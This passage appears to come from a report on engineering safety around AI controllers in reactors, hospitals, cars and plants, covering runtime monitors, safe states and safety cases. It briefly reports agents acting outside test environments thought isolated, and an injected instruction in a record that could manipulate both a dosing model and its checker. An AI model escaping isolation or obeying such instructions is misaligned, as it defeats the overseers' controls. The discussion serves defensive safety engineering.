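The standards organisation ASTM turned the pattern into an aviation standard, F3269, published in 2017 and revised in 2021. The standard separates the complex function from a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. A developer can then use a function that conventional methods cannot certify, provided the other parts are reliable enough to keep the aircraft within its limits. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing a joint process standard for the learned components themselves, according to *GURU* (2026), a proposal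 for supervising teams of AI agents in engineering.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex monitor takes control away from the AI, even if a slightly different command would have been safe. A shield changes only as much of the command as necessary. Suppose the reactor is at 116 °C, the next check is five seconds away, and the AI commands full heating power. That would bring the reactor to 126 °C, too hot for the backup to recover. A Simplex monitor would switch to the backup. If the temperature rises in proportion to the power, a shield can calculate that 40 percent power would raise it by only 4 °C, to 120 °C, and send that command instead.

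Shields are particularly useful in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for good results. Early in training, the model tries many bad actions, and a shield can block the dangerous ones. However, the model then never experiences the states the shield kept it out of, so if the shield were later removed, the model would be controlling the process with no training for those states.

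Simplex also assumes that engineers can verify the backup, which is difficult if recovery itself is complicated. When several aircraft are about to collide, for example, each needs an escape route that does not cross the others. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) let an unverified program plan the recovery and check each plan while the system runs. If a new plan fails the check, the system can use the last plan that passed. They prove that this prevents collisions in simulated groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes produce unsafe commands. Engineers have to verify only the program that checks the plans, but that program has to predict accurately how the aircraft will move.

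### Needless stops

A monitor that reacts too readily can make a system unusable. If the reactor's monitor checks once a second, or 86,400 times a day, and gives one false alarm per million checks, it would shut down the reactor for no reason about once every 12 days. Engineers could require three high readings in a row, but to make up for the two-second delay they would have to lower the switching point from 120 to 116 °C, closer to normal operation. If shutdowns are too frequent, the staff will be tempted to turn the monitor off.

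In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues including Sha consider this over-caution a major bottleneck for self-driving cars. They start from an earlier design in which a trained model drives and a conventional program looks for obstacles with a laser scanner. The program is certain to detect any obstacle at distance *x* that is at least *kx* + *b* tall, where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the program.

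With invented values of *k* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.1 metres, the program is certain to detect an obstacle half a metre high up to 20 metres away. Ignoring reaction time, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from about 64 kilometres per hour, so the guarantee doesn't hold at higher speeds. The earlier design could also respond to a missed obstacle only with a full stop, and it could slow the car considerably even when the trained model made no mistakes.

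Bansal and colleagues let the trained model try again when it proposes an unsafe action. The safety program reports which limits the action would violate and requests another. If the second proposal passes the check, the car uses it; otherwise, the safety program takes over. They prove that the result is always safe if the check is correct, a safe action is always available, and the safety program is operating within its stated limits. Designers have to add the time for the second attempt to the time needed for recovery.

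The other change lets the safety program use the lane markings that the trained model detects to check whether an obstacle is in the car's way. Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on unverified machine learning. Bansal and colleagues argue that the lane detector is acceptable because it and the model's obstacle detector don't use each other's output. But both can still read the same sensors. Dirt on a lens might hide an obstacle from the model and also shift the detected lane markings, and the safety program could then treat the obstacle as harmless.

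### Four years in a chemical plant

Since 2022, a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has used a trained model to control part of a process. The plant purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by distillation. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) reports that before then, conventional controllers could not handle one of the columns, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible.

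Yokogawa, which makes control equipment, trained a reinforcement-learning model on a simulator of the column. Engineers compared the model's commands with past and live data from the plant. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted. The model then controlled the column directly in a 35-day test. Yokogawa (2022) reports that everything produced during the test was good enough to sell. After almost a year of field testing, the plant's owner formally adopted the system (Yokogawa, 2023). It has run for more than four years and uses about 40 percent less steam than manual control.

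The plant kept its conventional protection, including its alarms and interlocks (devices that block an action unless certain conditions hold). Fixed rules limit the model's commands, and operators can turn the model off. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, said the model was "never the only safety barrier".

These reports come from the companies involved, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. They omit how often the rules or interlocks had to intervene, so the good record may be due to the model, the protection around it, or both. By the rule of three for testing, even four years without a failure, about 35,000 hours, would support a claim of no more than about one failure per 12,000 hours, which is good for a controller but far short of what a safety function needs.

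### Why protections fail together

Plants usually have several layers of protection. Suppose an AI controller overheats a reactor once a year. An alarm alerts the operator, who fails to act one time in ten. An automatic shutdown then fails one time in 100, and so does the mechanical relief valve behind it. If these failures are independent, the reactor bursts once in 100,000 years.

Now suppose the AI, the alarm and the shutdown all use the same thermometer, and it sticks at a low reading once in 50 years. The AI keeps heating, the alarm stays silent, and the shutdown never starts. Only the relief valve can then prevent a burst, so this one fault bursts the reactor once in 5,000 years, 20 times the rate first calculated for the whole plant.

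Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A simple way to estimate its effect is to assume that a fraction *β* of each protection's failures comes from causes that defeat all the protections at once. If each of two protections fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is

*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

With *p* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, or about one in 925.

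| Identical protections, each failing 1 time in 100 | Share of failures with a common cause | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 1 time in 10,000 |
| Two | A tenth | 1 time in 925 |
| Three | A tenth | 1 time in 999 |
| Two | A hundredth | 1 time in 5,050 |

Adding a third protection hardly helps, because a common cause defeats it too. Reducing the share of failures that have a common cause helps much more, and engineers can do this by using different sensors, separate power supplies, and programs that work in different ways.

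When redundant systems run identical software, nearly all their failures have a common cause. Two copies of the same trained model will usually make the same mistake on the same input, so a second copy adds almost no protection against it. *GURU* cites experience with digital equipment in nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is faults present in every copy of a program. The established defence is to use different designs, as ELEKTRA does, although an experiment with 27 versions of one program showed that different designs can still fail together.

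### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, relied on software to prevent its beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that did this, but the designers left them out of the Therac-25 because they trusted the software. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died.

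In two of the Therac-25 accidents, the operator selected X-ray treatment by mistake and quickly changed it to electron treatment. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program missed changes made during that time. X-ray treatment uses a much stronger beam, which normally passes through a metal target before it reaches the patient. The machine fired this stronger beam without the target in place.

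The Therac-20's software contained the same mistake, but its interlocks stopped the beam and a fuse blew, so the error was a nuisance to users and did not injure patients. Because the interlocks hid the error, the software appeared safer than it was.

An AI controller behind good interlocks can gain a reputation for safety. After several years without an accident, a manager may see the interlocks as an unnecessary expense. Before removing one, the manager would need to know how often that interlock has intervened and what would have happened without it.

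### Hazards that the monitor cannot measure

A monitor can protect only against dangers that show up in its readings. At Three Mile Island, a lamp in the control room indicated that the relief valve had received the command to close, but the valve was stuck open. An automatic checker connected to the same signal would have failed to detect the open valve, just as the operators did. It would have needed a sensor on the valve or a measurement of the flow through it.

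Simple sensors cannot detect many of the hazards of AI. A program can compare a drug dose with a fixed maximum, but a dose below the maximum can still kill a patient with weak kidneys. Similarly, the safety program in the laser-scanner design can detect that an obstacle exists but not whether it is a child or a cardboard box.

In some cases a monitor can instead check the assumptions behind the AI's advice. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends letting a learned controller act only while the assumptions behind it hold. For the dosing AI, a program could require a blood count from the last 24 hours, a drug that was in the test data, and a patient whose age and weight are within the tested range. These checks would exclude many cases in which the AI is likely to be wrong, but they would not exclude an unusual patient who meets all the conditions.

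### Guardian agents

A checker needs some medical knowledge to catch a dose that is dangerous for a patient with weak kidneys. John Fox and Subrata Das developed this approach in their book *Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications* (2000). *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (Fox, 2001) summarises the book, which presents PROforma, a language for writing medical decisions and treatment plans that a computer can carry out, and discusses how such programs can manage hazards.

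Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, suggest adding "guardian" functions to medical programs. A guardian would monitor how staff use the program and flag anything that looks unusual or harmful. It could also intervene if an action seems inappropriate or if nobody has responded to a hazard.

In *A Guardian Agent Approach to Safety in Medical Multi-agent Systems*, Modgil and Fox describe a guardian, a separate program that argues with other programs about whether a treatment is safe. Suppose a program for heart patients recommends aspirin. The guardian finds a stomach ulcer in the patient's record and objects that aspirin can cause bleeding. The heart program could choose another drug, or add one that protects the stomach. The guardian withdraws its objection if its knowledge supports adding the protective drug. A fixed rule against aspirin for ulcer patients would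 have blocked the treatment without any search for a safer version.

This flexibility makes the guardian harder to verify, and a guardian that accepts arguments can accept a bad one. ELEKTRA's rules cover a small domain of tracks, points and signals, while medicine has far more conditions and exceptions, and medical knowledge changes. If the guardian and the program it checks take their facts from the same record, and that record omits a patient's ulcer, neither program will take the ulcer into account.

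There is also little evidence that guardians prevent harm. In *The CREDO stack*, Fox cites 16 trials in which programs written in PROforma performed better than clinicians, and mentions a patient-assessment program in routine use at a hospital in Liverpool. This evidence supports using PROforma to write medical advice, but none of it comes from comparing a program with a guardian to the same program without one.

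### One AI checking another

A language model could act as a guardian without anyone writing down the medical knowledge it needs. It could read the doctor's notes as well as the laboratory values and flag a dose for reasons that no rule covers. But its errors are as hard to predict as those of the model it checks.

Suppose the dosing AI makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 recommendations, and a second model misses one error in 20. If the misses are independent of what caused the error, a dangerous dose gets past the second model once in 20,000 recommendations. But suppose half of the dosing AI's errors come from something that misleads both models, such as a wrong weight in the record or a mistake in medical texts that both learned from. The second model misses all of these and one in 20 of the others, so a dangerous dose gets through about once in 1,900 recommendations.

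A hospital can estimate how often the second model misses the dosing AI's errors by collecting real errors and counting the misses. Invented errors are a poor substitute because they may be easier to recognise. Using a model from a different company might help, but models trained on much the same text are likely to share some mistakes. An instruction in the record for the dosing AI to ignore the usual limits could also manipulate both models.

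In *GURU*, AI agents propose actions, conventional programs that engineers have validated serve as the backup, and a rules engine decides between them, so no learned model makes the final decision. A hospital could have a conventional program enforce the maximum dose and let a language model raise further objections. The language model could stop a dose but not approve one that the program had rejected. Its false alarms would still waste time and could delay treatment.

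### AI-written proofs

With Simplex and ELEKTRA, the checker has to be proved correct instead of the AI, so it matters how hard that is. For decades, such proofs took a great deal of work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as evidence that such proofs are now practical for far more software. The proofs came to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and took a few weeks. In the same month, Leip (2026),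 in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof that experts and AI models had worked on together. It covers a complete Linux program running on the type of processor found in most PCs.

Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program called a proof checker examines every step and rejects an invalid proof, and the AI then tries again. In Simplex, too, a simple component decides whether to accept what a complex one proposes.

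The proofs establish less than the word "verified" suggests. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that 239 test programs built from the libraries finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. They assume a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, and a program that does one thing at a time. The libraries may still contain other bugs.

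*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) gives an example of bugs that can remain in a program with machine-checked proofs. Claude ran the program 105 million times and found no memory errors in the application's own code, but it did find two bugs in parts that the proofs did not cover. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore wants developers to stop calling software "formally verified" and to state which properties they have proved and what they had to trust.

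These methods suit a monitor for a dangerous process because it is small and has a clear task. For the reactor, engineers would want proofs that the program never crashes and that it commands the switch to the backup within a stated time after any reading of 120 °C or more. Proofs like those for the 123 libraries cover crashes but not timing. If proofs took less work, more elaborate monitors could also become practical, such as one that interrupts production less often because it calculates how fast the reactor is heating up instead of relying on a fixed threshold. After a change to the monitor, an AI could write a new proof.

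The proofs do not cover the thermometer, the cooling valve or the figure of 2 °C per second. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) observe in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells verification, but the reactor example supports their point, since most of what could go wrong with its monitor lies in these unproved assumptions. Having the same AI write both the monitor and the statement to be proved also creates a new common cause of failure, because the AI may misread the requirement in the same way both times and the proof checker would accept the result. Somebody who knows the process still has to compare that statement with the hazard analysis.

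## Safe states and limits on authority

When an independent checker takes control away from an AI, the process has to end up in a safe state, a condition in which people can leave it without it causing harm. Designers have to choose this state before the system goes into use, because the equipment needed to reach it has to survive the fault. They can also limit the AI's authority so that it does less damage before anybody notices a fault.

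*Safety*, a textbook chapter on software that uses machine learning, borrows an example from Leveson to show that limiting the damage can work better than preventing faults. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas early can make the tank safer even with thinner walls.

### Stopping, continuing or handing over

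A system with a fault can stop, continue with reduced function, or hand control to a person. The right choice depends mainly on what happens if the process receives no more commands.

| Process | If commands simply stop | Suitable response | What still has to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | The reaction may go on producing heat | Stop the feed and the heating, and keep cooling | Cooling, stirrer |
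| Aircraft in flight | It cannot stop in the air | Continue with simpler controls and land | Basic instruments, flight controls, a pilot or a backup program |
| Ventilator | The patient may stop getting air | Continue with fixed settings and call staff | Air supply, power, alarm |
| Car | It may roll on or block the road | Pull over, or brake in the lane if it cannot | Brakes, steering, some view of the road |

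Engineers often fit chemical reactors with spring-loaded valves, so that a power failure closes the valve that feeds in chemicals and opens the one that lets in cooling water.

If an AI that adjusts a ventilator fails, it is safer to return to the last settings a clinician approved than to keep the AI's last command, because the AI may have been setting the pressure wrongly for an hour. The ventilator should also sound an alarm so that staff can come and, if necessary, pump air by hand with a breathing bag. Turning up the oxygen as a precaution does not suit every patient, since too much can damage a premature baby's eyes.

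Airliners with electronic flight controls can switch to simpler control modes when their sensors disagree. The pilot can still steer but loses some automatic protections, such as the one against stalling.

Handing control to a person does not put the process in a safe state, because the process keeps running while the person works out what to do. A handover therefore needs a fallback in case nobody responds in time.

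### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the failure affected 130,000 customers at one point. Videos showed several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

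A single car that stops when it is unsure usually causes only a short delay, but in San Francisco many cars were unsure at the same time for the same reason. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

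A calculation with invented numbers shows how suddenly this can happen. If ten people answer requests and each request takes 30 seconds, together they can handle 1,200 an hour. At 1,100 requests an hour, most cars get an answer quickly. At 1,500, the queue grows by 300 an hour, and after the first hour a new request waits 15 minutes. The queue stops growing only when so many cars are standing still that the rest send no more than 1,200 requests an hour.

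The blackout was what engineers call a common cause, a single event that made many cars need help at once. If designers had estimated the number of helpers from ordinary days, when cars need help at different times and places, their estimate would have been far too low.

Stopped cars can also block one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers might have had to free particular cars first. Working in that order may be difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

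City officials urged residents to stay off the streets, and as the outage continued, Waymo paused its service in the area. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. For the fleet, this was a better safe state than stopping at the junctions, because parked cars leave the road open for emergency vehicles. A designer could automate this switch, for example by having the fleet stop accepting passengers and start parking once more than 20 cars are waiting for an answer.

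Waymo chose a different main remedy, which was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that this update was under way. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. The company also promised to improve its emergency procedures, coordinate with the mayor's office, and update its training for emergency services, which more than 25,000 people had already taken.

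Fewer requests shorten the queues, but people also check fewer crossings. Whether this makes the cars more dangerous depends on how often helpers used to stop a car from making a mistake, which Waymo's account doesn't report. If helpers almost always confirmed the car's plan, removing the check has made the cars little more dangerous.

### How long a handover takes

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton measured how quickly 26 people took back control of a simulated car at 70 miles per hour. The situation was not urgent, so the drivers could choose when to take over. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest driver took 25.7 seconds, in which a car at that speed would travel about 800 metres.

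Drivers respond faster in an emergency. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, many of them with urgent situations, and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds, with longer times for drivers holding a device such as a phone. The average is the wrong figure for a designer to use, because about half of all drivers may be slower. The studies also stopped timing when the driver started to steer or brake, which a driver may do without having understood the situation.

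The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping gives drivers time to respond to a request to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop on its own, and it then brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 kilometres per hour, it covers about 360 metres while waiting and at least another 160 while braking. The car therefore has to be able to drive itself safely for more than half a kilometre after the request. If a fault makes this impossible, it has to begin stopping sooner.

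The same reasoning applies to industrial plants, where operators must have time to notice the alarm, understand the problem and act before recovery becomes impossible. For example, the reactor that heats up by 2 °C per second must stay below 150 °C, and its backup needs 15 seconds to stop the rise. If an alarm sounds at 110 °C, the reactor reaches its limit in 20 seconds, which leaves the operator five seconds to start the backup. In the COPMA-II experiment, crews with paper procedures took 209 seconds on average to begin responding to an accident, so this reactor needs an automatic shutdown. If it heated up by 2 °C per minute instead, the operator would have almost 20 minutes, and a handover would be reasonable.

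A handover can fail even when people have time to respond. In June 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic. The autopilot switched off, and the flight controls changed to a simpler mode without protection against stalling. The sensors recovered within about a minute, but one pilot had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. According to the French investigators' 2012 report, it hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had switched off, and all 228 people on board died. The crew had to take over and interpret conflicting readings while flying with less protection.

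In a better handover, the person learns what has failed, what still works and how much time is left. Where possible, the automation should first bring the process to a steady condition, such as a constant temperature or a lower speed. The person also needs recent practice, which is hard to ensure when the automation rarely fails.

### Limits on conditions, rates and scale

Designers can avoid many of these emergencies by restricting where and when the AI works. A car may be allowed to drive itself only on mapped streets in good visibility, or a reactor's AI may be allowed to take over only once production is steady. The system then has to detect that it is about to leave the permitted conditions while there is still time to stop or hand over control. A car has to detect fog before the fog blocks its view of the road.

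Limits on rates can make a shutdown safer. Suppose a chemical reaction produces enough heat to raise the vessel's contents by 200 °C if the cooling fails and all the ingredients react. Operators can add one ingredient gradually, so that most of it reacts before more arrives. If they stop the feed and the cooling fails at the same moment, the temperature can still reach

*T*ₘₐₓ = *T* + *x* × 200 °C

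where *T* is the current temperature and *x* is the amount of the ingredient that has not yet reacted, as a fraction of a full batch. At 100 °C and with a limit of 150 °C, *x* must stay below 0.25. A program outside the AI can enforce this by limiting the feed rate and tracking how much has reacted.

An AI could break this limit by lowering the temperature, which seems cautious but slows the reaction and lets the unreacted ingredient build up. A limit on temperature alone would not prevent this.

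Dose limits can have similar gaps. If a hospital allows its dosing AI to raise a dose by at most 10 percent in each round of treatment, eight increases of 10 percent turn 100 mg into 214 mg. The hospital also needs a limit on each single dose and, for drugs such as adriamycin that do lasting damage, a limit on the lifetime total.

Staged deployment limits how many people an undiscovered fault can affect. Suppose an AI seriously harms one patient in 200. If a group of hospitals introduces it for 20,000 patients at once, about 100 will be harmed. If the hospitals start with 600 patients, about three will be harmed, and there is a 95 percent chance of at least one case. Staged deployment helps only if staff connect the injuries with the AI. In a disease that often causes the same kind of injury, three extra cases among 600 patients could easily go unnoticed.

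A small first stage may also miss problems that come from scale, such as the confirmation requests in San Francisco. Before adding more cars, a company can simulate a citywide blackout with the planned number of cars and helpers and measure how long the cars wait. *Safety* suggests going further and deliberately feeding wrong predictions into a working system to check that the rest of the system can cope. That is sensible for a program that recommends films, but engineers should test a reactor or dosing system this way only on a simulator or a test installation.

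### Keeping AI away from the controls

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as power stations and waterworks. The advice is voluntary, but it takes the firm position that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, because they are unreliable and can invent information.

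The agencies describe a plant's computers as a series of levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 to office networks at levels 4 and 5. Small predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, where they might warn that a pump is wearing out. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, using data copied from the plant if necessary.

CISA prefers that the plant send out the data the AI needs and that the AI have no permanent connection back in. A one-way link can enforce this physically. One common type has a light source at the plant's end of an optical fibre and only a light sensor at the other end, so no command can travel back, even if an attacker has taken over the AI.

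An AI with read-only access can still cause harm through the people who use its output. One of the agencies' examples is a hypothetical AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk listed in the example is that staff might replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be worse, particularly if the plant has relied on the predictions and cut back its inspections. The same guidance recommends training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses.

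An AI that controls equipment must send commands into the plant, so it cannot use a one-way link that only carries data out. For these systems, CISA recommends limiting what the AI may do without human involvement. It also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Human approval is therefore useful for slow decisions, such as setting the next day's temperature target, but in a fast process the plant has to rely on fixed limits and automatic protection.

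The plant must also be able to run without the AI. CISA advises owners to set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or manual operation, and to include in their emergency plans how to bypass or replace a failed AI. Buyers should ask whether a product works without a constant internet connection and whether they can switch off its AI features themselves.

This fallback can deteriorate while nobody uses it. If an AI has gradually moved a process closer to its limits to save energy, the old controller may have to take over in conditions it was never tuned for. Engineers can restrict the AI to conditions that the old controller can handle, and practise the changeover regularly. CISA wants new AI systems to be tested in a similar way before they reach the plant, first on separate test equipment and then in more realistic setups with real hardware.

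### When an agent should fail its task

For an AI agent that runs commands and uses other software, the closest equivalent of a safe stop is to give up the task. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released as a draft in September 2026, applies this idea to Microsoft's own MAI models. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) explains that a model must fail its task if success would meaningfully violate the code.

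The draft also limits the agent's authority. Each piece of autonomous work has an agreed stopping condition, and the agent may not continue past it or restart without new permission. The agent should have only the access it needs, and it must never resist interruption or shutdown. Instructions it finds in a file, on a web page or in another AI's message carry no authority by default. For example, a sentence hidden in a maintenance report could not authorise the agent to open a valve.

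Stopping partway is safe only if the unfinished work is harmless. Suppose a hospital has an agent move 300 prescriptions from an old computer system to a new one, and the agent stops after 120. If both systems are in use, some patients may get their drugs twice. The hospital can avoid this by having the agent prepare the complete list in a separate place while the old system stays in use. A pharmacist then checks the list and switches the hospital to the new system in one step. If the agent fails before the switch, nothing changes for the patients. The agent also has to report that it failed, because otherwise the staff may assume the work is done.

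Some actions have no such intermediate stage. Nobody can undo an injection, and a half-finished change to a reactor may be worse than either the old settings or the new ones. An agent should start such a change only if a conventional program can finish it or return the process to a safe state without the agent.

A written code cannot replace limits outside the model, because a model that wrongly judges an action to be allowed will still take it. Microsoft was not yet using its draft code in training when it published the draft, and it plans a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code also does not cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. Hennis advises buyers to treat the code as evidence rather than as a control. Some of its promises are specific enough to test. For example, a hospital could give an agent tasks that can be completed only by exceeding a dose limit,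 and count how often the agent stops.

In evaluations in 2026, AI agents acted outside environments that their testers thought were isolated. Engineers therefore have to test the isolation before they connect an agent to anything near a dangerous process. They can try to reach the control network, the internet and other agents from inside the agent's environment, using its permissions. On a one-way link, they can send data in the forbidden direction and check that nothing arrives. They have to repeat these tests whenever somebody changes the network, the software or the agent's permissions, because a connection opened temporarily for a repair can stay open for years.

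## The safety case and the regulator

Before an AI adviser is used in a control room, someone has to decide whether its developers have done enough to show that it is safe. They may have a hazard analysis, hundreds of test results and a plan for running the plant without the adviser. In many dangerous industries, the system's owner first writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A regulator or another outsider then looks for weaknesses in it.

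Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Safety cases suit regulation in which the authorities set a goal and the owner shows how the plant meets it. This approach is convenient for AI, which has few established design rules, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever reads the case.

### A small safety case for a control-room adviser

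*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence establishes facts, as a set of test results does. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and writers can easily leave it out because they already believe it.

In the following invented example, the operator of a nuclear plant wants an AI that reads the sensors in an emergency and tells the crew which written procedure to follow.

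| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The adviser leads the crew into a wrong action in fewer than one emergency in 1,000 |
| Setting | Version 3.1 of the adviser, in this control room, with two trained operators, in emergencies that the written procedures cover |
| Claim about the advice | The adviser is wrong, or wrongly silent, in fewer than one emergency in 100 |
| Evidence | 300 simulated emergencies without an error |
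| Claim about the crew | The crew follows fewer than one in ten pieces of wrong advice |
| Evidence | 30 errors planted in simulator sessions, none of which misled a crew |
| Claim about isolation | The adviser can affect the plant only through the crew |
| Evidence | Drawings of the one-way data link, and failed attempts to send data back through it |

The argument is that the adviser errs in one emergency in 100 and the crew follows one error in 10, so a wrong action occurs in one emergency in 1,000. The isolation claim rules out any other route to a wrong action. The rule of three for failure-free tests supports each of the two rates with 95 percent confidence, so both hold with at least 90 percent confidence. The crew's target of one in 10 is ambitious, since radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning still matched about 30 percent of its wrong diagnoses.

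A defeater is a doubt that would overturn the conclusion. One defeater here is that the people who planted the 30 errors may have chosen obvious ones, such as advice about a burst pipe when every reading was normal. Many of the adviser's real errors will come from a stuck sensor, and the crew may not notice them because it reads the same sensor. If crews follow the wrong advice in half of these cases, the limit rises to one emergency in 200, five times the claimed rate, even though every test result in the table is correct. Another thousand tests of the same kind would not remove this doubt. The owner could repeat the crew test with stuck sensors and with errors made by earlier versions of the adviser, or make a weaker claim.

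### The IAEA's questions, then and now

In its 1998 report, the IAEA expected it would be some time before anyone made an acceptable case for expert systems in safety-critical uses. For less critical roles that still affected safety, it wanted a safety case and listed six questions a regulator was likely to ask. Most of these questions apply to a trained model with little change.

| Question in 1998 | Answer for the invented adviser | What a reviewer would add now |
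|---|---|---|
| What is the system's role? | It recommends a procedure | Can it act on its own, through any tool or connection? |
| How much does the plant rely on it? | The automatic shutdown works without it | Will the crew rely on it more after a year of good advice? |
| Is it the operator's only source of information or advice? | No, the crew keeps its instruments and paper procedures | Do the other sources use the same sensors? |
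| If the system is badly designed, what happens when the operator follows its advice? | The crew may start the wrong procedure and lose time | Would anyone notice in time to recover? |
| Does anyone claim a figure for its reliability? | Yes, fewer than one error in 100 emergencies | For which version, and in which conditions? |
| What justifies the figure? | 300 simulated emergencies | Has anybody outside the project tried to refute it? |

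The IAEA also wanted evidence that the developers had written down the requirements, controlled the quality of their work, and tested the final system against those requirements. If they had built the system on a commercial software package, it wanted such evidence for both the package and the plant's own rules. A plant that rents a language model today faces the same demand, and the supplier may refuse to share its records.

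In some of its suggestions, the IAEA anticipated trained models. It suggested that developers of neural networks record and control what the network had learned. It also suggested that the plant store the advice given to operators, together with the state of the AI at that moment, so that investigators could analyse both after an incident.

### Three uses of AI in TR 5469

The IEC 61508 standard assumes that developers start from a specification, which a trained model does not have. ISO and IEC published *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469) in January 2024 to help engineers deal with this. It covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop a safety function. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance and sets no requirements.

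It also shows one way to sort applications by how closely the AI is involved in safety. The reactor examples in this table are additions.

| Level | Where the AI is | Reactor example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system, where it can make automatic decisions | A model that triggers the shutdown |
| A2 | In a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A model that looks for faults in the shutdown system |
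| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A model that writes code for the shutdown system |
| B2 | Only in development, for a function that makes no automatic decisions | A model that writes code for a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A controller whose errors make shutdowns more frequent |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A document search tool on a separate network |

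A second scale classifies the technology by whether engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards. They can for Class I, they need additional methods for Class II, and they know of no adequate methods for Class III. A language model that triggers a shutdown would probably fall into A1 and Class III.

The invented adviser is harder to classify. If the automatic shutdown covers every dangerous event, the adviser belongs in level C. If the plant relies on the crew to shut down the reactor in some events, the adviser supports a safety function and belongs in A2. The same software can therefore need much stronger evidence in one plant than in another.

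*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests measuring how often an AI agent takes an unsafe action, whether it waits for confirmation, and whether people can interrupt it. These measurements could serve as evidence in a safety case, although they do not set a limit on what is acceptable.

The successor to TR 5469 is a three-part technical specification, TS 22440. In its project entries, titled *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN describes Part 1 as requirements for use with existing safety standards and Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 contains examples. According to the British standards body BSI, specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together. Comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026, and drafts at that stage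 still need further revision and a vote.

### Who approves the system

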